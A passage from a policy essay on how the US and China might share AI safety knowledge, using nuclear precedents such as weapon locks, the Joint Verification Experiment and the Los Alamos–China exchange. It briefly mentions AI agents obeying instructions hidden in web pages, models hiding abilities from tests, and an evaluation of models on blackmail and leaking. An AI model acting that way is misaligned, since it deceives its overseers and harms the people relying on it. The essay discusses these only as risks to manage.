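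In the last row, the method makes each use of the rival's AI a third less dangerous, but the rival then trusts its systems more and uses them 50% more often. The total risk returns to 3%, and the leader has given up half a month without reducing it. With the other numbers unchanged, an increase in use of about 38% is enough to cancel the gain.

The calculation leaves out anything the leader learns in return, which would favour sharing. The months gained are close to zero for protocols, so even a tiny fall in risk justifies the work, but they could determine whether work on a new training method is justified.

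### Safer systems and earlier use

The table's last row is a simple version of the common objection that a safer model is also easier to put to use. Companies hold back AI agents that might delete files or obey instructions hidden in a web page, and the Singapore participants described reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting agents. Armed forces have the same worries, and commanders have good reason not to use a system they don't trust to tell a tank from a school bus. An American method for resisting misleading images could therefore help the Chinese army as well as Chinese hospitals.

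The usual argument for sharing safety research with a rival is strong for methods that let people monitor or stop a system, but weak for methods that make it better at its task. The argument is that unreliable weapons in a rival's hands endanger everyone, which is why the United States once shared nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union. A device that prevents unauthorised use doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas better target recognition does improve a drone. Even a good off switch may encourage a commander to take more risks, so this distinction only partly solves the problem.

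### Tests as instructions

A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone develop that ability. If American experts write a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a rival could use the score to measure its progress towards building a model that can. Bucknall and colleagues raise this concern themselves. The questions may also show which steps American experts consider hardest.

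Two facts weaken the objection. In the *Safetywashing* data, more capable models knew more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with correlations between 81% and 88%, so a developer can give a model more of this dangerous knowledge just by improving its general abilities. Chinese laboratories also have biologists and hackers who can write their own tests. The two sides could share less sensitive parts of the work, such as ways to keep test questions out of training data or to detect when a model is hiding an ability. They could also run tests in a secure computing environment that keeps the questions private. For the most detailed weapons tests, though, the objection seems right, and the questions should not leave the country that wrote them.

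### Skills that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found none that had succeeded from published papers alone, and the successful ones had contact with people who had already built the laser. In AI, an experienced engineer may recognise early that a long training run is going wrong, or know which promising ideas have already failed. A conversation about safety could pass on some of this knowledge without either person intending it.

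Chinese researchers who lost American co-authors saw their work suffer, while the output of those who had only read American papers held up. This gives the objection some support, because working together evidently provided something that reading did not, although American co-authors also bring equipment, data and reputation.

AI papers and code together convey more of the skill than a description of a laser did, because researchers often publish their code and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Skill also passes in both directions, which matters more to Americans now that Chinese models are close behind. Two engineers who share a laboratory for a year will teach each other far more than two officials who spend a day defining an "AI incident", which is another reason why protocols are safer than joint experiments.

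Avoiding contact has risks too, because safety methods also depend on tacit knowledge. If Chinese engineers can't make a published safeguard work without advice, sharing only papers may keep American expertise at home without reducing the risk of accidents.

### What the rival learns anyway

A general reply to all these objections is that published safety work already reaches China, and export rules allow this. For example, Bucknall and colleagues cited a 2023 paper by Peking University researchers as their source for RLHF's effect on capabilities. The researchers had built a version of RLHF that scores helpfulness and harm separately. Chinese scientists were improving the method within a few years of its publication, and Western scientists were learning from them.

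This reply is correct about published work, but it proves less than its supporters hope. An American who explains a method that a Chinese laboratory already has gives away almost nothing but also prevents almost no accidents, so both sides of the inequality shrink. The reply also doesn't apply to unpublished methods, which companies keep private largely because they are useful.

Cooperation can still affect whether developers apply published safety research. Wang and colleagues compared models from seven developers after adjusting for general knowledge. Differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on a test of blackmail and leaking, and for more than half on a test of resistance to misuse. The sample was small and the comparison can't show the cause. But all seven developers had access to the same published research, so part of the variation probably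 comes from how much effort each put into safety. A shared standard, with a way to verify compliance, could change that effort without revealing how to build a stronger model.

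## Arrangements for sharing safety knowledge with a rival

American scientists and officials have shared safety knowledge with nuclear rivals since the 1960s, deciding each time how much to explain. They told the Soviet Union how to lock a nuclear weapon, measured nuclear explosions alongside Soviet scientists, and showed Chinese institutes how to guard nuclear material. Several current proposals for AI draw on these precedents.

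### Locks for Soviet weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to stop a thief or rogue officer from setting it off. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, after members of Congress found some of them lightly guarded. The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans.

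In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea behind permissive action links (PALs), the locks on American nuclear weapons, in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The US government alone decided what to share, and it disclosed the principle and basic design but kept back the detailed engineering of its own locks and weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. The disclosure was a one-off, so there was no continuing programme that a later dispute could end. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much American advice contributed to them.

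China later asked for similar help and was refused. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request home from a 1982 visit to China's nuclear test site. Energy Department officials replied that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. That reading was doubtful because the treaty's ban on helping with weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and China had already tested its first bomb in 1964. By 1994, scientists at Los Alamos thought China might have got the technology from Russia instead.

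### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It was still not in force in the late 1980s, largely because American officials doubted they could detect cheating. Soviet scientists favoured measuring the size of a test with seismographs. The Americans preferred to bury a cable close to the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

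The two governments agreed to try both methods on the same explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in present-day Kazakhstan. Each side let the other's scientists and instruments into one of its most secret sites, under a written agreement that diplomats had negotiated in detail.

Neither side shared its bomb design. This took care, because a cable so close to a nuclear weapon can also pick up electrical signals that reveal how the weapon works. The verification rules the two governments signed in 1990 let the host install equipment to block those signals. The treaty came into force that December, so the experiment had achieved its purpose and ended.

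Having both sides measure the same explosion was a good choice, because any disagreement had to come from the instruments. But the inspectors needed to measure only the explosion's size, for which the treaty had already set a limit, whereas no single number describes how dangerous an AI model is.

### The US–China laboratory exchange

Chinese physicists began visiting Los Alamos in 1978, and Chinese weapons designers followed in the 1980s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the laboratory from 1986 to 1997, promoted the exchange, so his account of it is that of an interested party. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he worried about how well China guarded its nuclear material. In October 1994 he led a small group to Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads.

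CAEP proposed eight subjects for joint work, including shock waves, laser fusion and computational physics, which have civilian uses but also interest nuclear weapon designers. Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with basic science, and to add work on protecting nuclear material and on weapon safety.

The State Department allowed much less. It confined the first joint work to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and officials from six government bodies oversaw all contact. The department left out weapons safety, even though the Los Alamos scientists suspected that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive in a Chinese warhead could set off a nuclear blast.

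Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The most important event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine the technologies for tracking and protecting nuclear material. The exchange ended within a year of the demonstration.

### The Cox Report

A US House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox had been investigating whether American satellite companies helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it widened the inquiry to spying at the nuclear laboratories. In its report, published in May 1999, the committee alleged that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It predicted that China would use the information in its next generation of weapons and said that security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal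 standards.

The allegations relied heavily on an informant who had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles.

All nine members of the committee, from both parties, adopted the report. But one of the Democrats, John Spratt, later wrote in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee learned of the W88 loss late and took testimony on it at only two hearings. As a result, he wrote, the record on it was "much thinner" than on the satellites.

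In *The Cox Committee Report*, a group brought together by Stanford University went further (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). It found that the committee's only support for its claim about the whole arsenal was the informant and his data on one system. The committee also had not separated what China had stolen from what China had worked out itself or read in public sources. The group thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky also complained, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, that the committee had not weighed the losses against the benefits of scientific contact. These critics had interests too, since Panofsky had worked closely with Chinese physicists and another member of the group handled Chinese affairs at the Lawrence Livermore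 weapons laboratory.

The most balanced assessment came from a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah. It concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, including basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up its later work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It could not determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from conferences, publications, leaks, contact with foreign scientists or its own research.

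Nobody has shown publicly that a weapons secret leaked through the laboratory exchange. The workshops began in 1996, a year after the informant came forward, which counts in the exchange's favour. It is harder to rule out leaks during the looser visits of the 1980s. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to telling Chinese scientists about classified laser research during a trip to China in 1985. His trip was unrelated to the later programme, but it shows how a scientific visit can go wrong when nobody has settled beforehand what the visitor may discuss.

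Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists wanted above all to learn how American laboratories train people and organise research. No list of approved subjects would have stopped this kind of transfer. CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines and opened its own graduate school. Hecker sees this as ordinary learning, but an American defence official could reasonably fear a well-run rival laboratory more than a stolen drawing. The Americans also learned a lot. Of the five who toured China's test site in 1990, three had backgrounds in intelligence analysis.

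### How the exchange ended

The FBI had come to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker nevertheless believes Lee's security violations were serious.

China broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories, and Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged American scientists from seeking it. When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchange, the general in charge of China's weapons research, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials were willing to write "legal" but not "beneficial", because they still believed the Cox Report. The Chinese weapons scientists, whose reputations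 had suffered from the claim that they were copyists, would not return without the letter.

Work with China's civilian institutes continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped to improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a separate programme that Stanford ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which covered protection against nuclear terrorism. Rivalry has stopped official work on the subject, but experts from both countries met in July 2026 at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that helped to organise the meeting.

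Russia's weapons laboratories had been working with CAEP since the early 1990s. Hecker found that this work concentrated on weapons-relevant science, which the Americans had refused to discuss. When the American exchange ended, Washington therefore lost its insight into CAEP, while China kept a partner that shared more.

### When such sharing works

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American decisions about nuclear safety assistance in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that a country's interest in preventing accidents with a rival's weapons is often not enough to make it share safety technology, and that much depends on how complicated the technology is. An official can explain a simple lock in a speech, but a complicated safety system takes skills that scientists have to teach in person, and they may reveal how the weapon works in the process. Governments will accept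 that risk only if the scientists on both sides have worked together long enough to trust each other and to know what not to reveal.

The nuclear cases broadly fit this argument. Sharing knowledge of the first PALs required no relationship. In the 1990s American laboratories built close ties with their Russian counterparts and did far more with them than with CAEP, where contact was newer and officials controlled it tightly. But Washington was also much more afraid of loose Russian weapons than of Chinese ones, so trust between scientists explains only part of the difference.

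RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL precedent to AI. It suggests that the United States may want, for its own sake, to make Chinese AI safer, and that discussing risk-management procedures or incident reports is safer than discussing technical matters. It also says that experts may need to start meeting now to cooperate later. These two pieces of advice partly conflict, because engineers who discuss only procedures and incident reports will not build the working trust that Ding considers necessary for complicated technology.

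Some AI safety measures are as easy to explain as an early PAL, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. Keeping a safeguard effective against users determined to get around it is harder to explain, like Ding's complicated systems, because it depends heavily on skills that papers don't describe.

### Six designs for AI

| Arrangement | What crosses | Main risk it removes | Status |
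|---|---|---|---|
| Published work only | Papers and released code | Breaking export rules | In use |
| Risk tiers | Whatever a project's tier permits | Researchers having to guess what is allowed | Proposed in April 2026 |
| Meetings in a third country | Opinions and joint statements | Visa refusals | In use |
| Standards bodies | Draft rules and technical comments | Needing a licence to talk to a blacklisted organisation | In use |
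| Openly built verification tools | The design of the tool | A partner hiding a flaw in it | Proposed for use between rivals |
| Separate tests to a shared protocol | Test methods and scores | Giving a rival access to a model | Related work tried among allies |

### Published work only

Researchers who exchange only published work need no new agreement and can stay within export rules with little legal advice. But they cannot discuss findings too dangerous to publish, such as a way to bypass the safeguards on most chatbots.

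Software companies deal with a similar problem by privately warning the maker of a faulty program and publishing the details once the flaw is fixed. US export rules make some allowance for this, since the control-list entry on technology for breaking into computers does not apply to reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it. A clear equivalent for AI safeguards would help, but privately warning a blacklisted developer such as Zhipu could still require a licence.

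The most likely failure is an accidental disclosure in conversation after the lecture. An employer can reduce this risk by agreeing with its staff before the trip which subjects to avoid.

### Risk tiers

Brookings' *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?* recommends judging collaborations by their costs and benefits rather than ending them all. In the Quincy Institute's guidelines, Wagner and Simon try to turn that idea into a procedure. They ask what kind of harm joint work in a research field could do, how likely that harm is, and how bad it would be. A field is green, meaning open to everyone, if the risk is low on all three, yellow if one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences alone could be catastrophic.

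The scheme would sort some AI safety work sensibly. A shared definition of an AI incident would be green, and a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be red, whatever the likelihood of misuse. But the guidelines do not divide AI work this finely. They provisionally place all AI in red, as one of seven fields that need further discussion, and suggest that theoretical machine learning and language processing might move to yellow or green. They have no separate entry for AI safety, although standards and measurement are green.

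Moving AI safety to the yellow category might not open it to China. The guidelines first define yellow as work with allies only, such as Britain and Australia. Their table of fields, which Wagner and Simon compiled with the help of the AI model Claude, also uses yellow for work that needs case-by-case scrutiny. The second meaning fits their purpose better, because Wagner and Simon want American scientists to work with China in fields where China leads. But a university lawyer reading the first definition would refuse a Chinese partner.

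Scientific societies would convene panels of specialists to sort the fields, and government officials could advise but not decide. Researchers would register yellow projects, naming the partner and the general subject but giving no technical details. Wagner and Simon want rules against using the register for enforcement or surveillance. Scientists who remember the China Initiative may doubt that such rules would hold, since Congress or a prosecutor could demand the records. If cautious researchers don't register their projects, the register will mostly list projects that raise no concern.

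Lists also go out of date, which is largely why government auditors in 2006 found the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies to be "of limited value". Wagner and Simon propose a yearly review, which may suit chemistry but is slow for AI. Funding agencies would also have to accept the result. The National Science Foundation's proposed ban is based on the partner's institution, so it could forbid a green project with a listed university.

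### Meetings in a third country

Chinese and American specialists already meet in places such as Singapore, where neither side needs the other's visa. The main drawbacks are travel and the host's influence over the agenda. Export controls still apply. An American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Singapore needs the same licence as one who sends it to Beijing.

A meeting abroad also depends on China letting its experts travel. Hecker writes that Beijing severely restricted foreign travel by the nuclear experts he worked with after 2013, so Stanford had to hold most of its seminars in China. Chinese limits on AI researchers' travel could likewise force meetings in Singapore to move to China.

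If these arrangements fail, it will probably be through a long series of pleasant meetings that change little. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore, which found that US–China nuclear dialogues had helped each side understand the other's terms and fears but had produced no lasting change in policy. Roberts recommended clearer backing from officials and more attention to practical measures. AI meetings could follow that advice by ending with a task for each side, such as trying out the same incident form.

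### Standards bodies and the export exemption

Engineers from rival companies have long met in standards bodies to agree on common technical rules. After the Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei in 2019, some Americans stopped contributing to meetings that Huawei attended, because they feared that a technical comment might count as an illegal export. This gave Huawei more influence over the resulting standards, although Washington wanted it to have less.

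The Commerce Department made an exception for standards work with Huawei in 2020 and extended it to other organisations on the Entity List in 2022. The 2022 version lets Americans share less sensitive technology and software without a licence if they are helping to develop a standard meant for publication. It does not cover a private research project with the same people, or closed model weights that need their own licence.

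An American can therefore discuss a draft AI standard with an engineer from a blacklisted company more freely than they could discuss almost any other unpublished work. The two sides could, for example, agree in a standard for protecting model weights on what a secure system must achieve, while each kept its own defences secret. Countries have done this for years with encryption equipment. The discussion would have to stay general, because an engineer who explains why a rule is needed may reveal a weakness in their employer's network.

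The drawback of formal international standards is that they often take several years to develop, while AI companies release new models every few months. Standards bodies could start with procedures that change slowly, such as rules on who must be told about an incident and how soon.

Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards, which increases the risk that one country's industry will capture the standard-setting process. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as the exception. The risk is also a reason for Americans to attend the meetings, since they cannot object to a draft if they are absent.

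### Verification tools built in the open

If two governments agreed to limit the size of the models their companies train, neither would trust a device for checking compliance that the other had built in secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such a device in public and rewarding people who find flaws in it. The two countries could then share its design without sharing the models and data it checks.

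Making code public makes a hidden flaw easier to find but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free program that much of the internet's software relies on. Someone using a false identity had spent about two years earning the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer. Part of the attack was in the packaged version that people installed but not in the public code that reviewers would normally read.

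A verification tool would face the same danger from much richer attackers. Inspectors would need to confirm that the installed version matched the published one and that nobody had altered the chip it ran on. An intelligence service that found a flaw might keep it secret rather than collect the reward. The builders would have to pay for reviewers and repeated inspections, and publishing the design would let cheats study it.

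The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, solved a simpler version of this problem. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carried only approved cameras, with an agreed limit on how much detail they could record. The method worked for years, but a trusted instrument cannot force countries to keep an agreement, even if it can show that they are breaking it. The United States left the treaty in 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia followed.

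Researchers have designed ways to check what data or computing power a developer used, but the methods are immature. Britain and Singapore have published free software for testing AI models, and a network of government AI institutes used both programs in a trial. The trial shows that governments can share open tools, though rivals did not build these together.

### Separate tests to a shared protocol

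Each country could test its own models on its own computers and send the other the results. Both would follow a shared protocol for what to test, how many attempts a model gets and how to score it. Neither side would see the other's weights, and each could keep its most sensitive questions private. American and British government testers went further in 2024, when they jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release. There is no public record of the United States and China doing anything similar.

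This privacy means each side has to trust the other's figures. A low score on a test of hacking skill may mean the model is harmless, or that the testers did not try very hard. A developer could also train its model on the test questions, or submit a less dangerous version than the one it sells.

The United States and China could start by testing the same freely downloadable model, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. The weights are already public, so neither country would have to reveal a secret model. Because both would be testing the same model, any difference in the results would have to come from the testing.

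The protocol would need enough tasks to distinguish a real difference from chance. The model might complete 40% of the American tasks and 25% of the Chinese ones, even though the two sides had designed them to be equally hard. If the tests were in fact equally hard, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time with 100 tasks each, but about 30% of the time with 20 each. With only 20, the two sides could keep disputing whether the gap meant anything.

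Agreement on a public model would show that the two sets of testers could get the same answer when neither had a reason to cheat, but not that either side was honest about its secret models. To go further, each government could let the other choose a few extra questions at short notice, or let observers watch a test without touching the model. Each step would make the results more believable but also show the rival more of how the model behaves.
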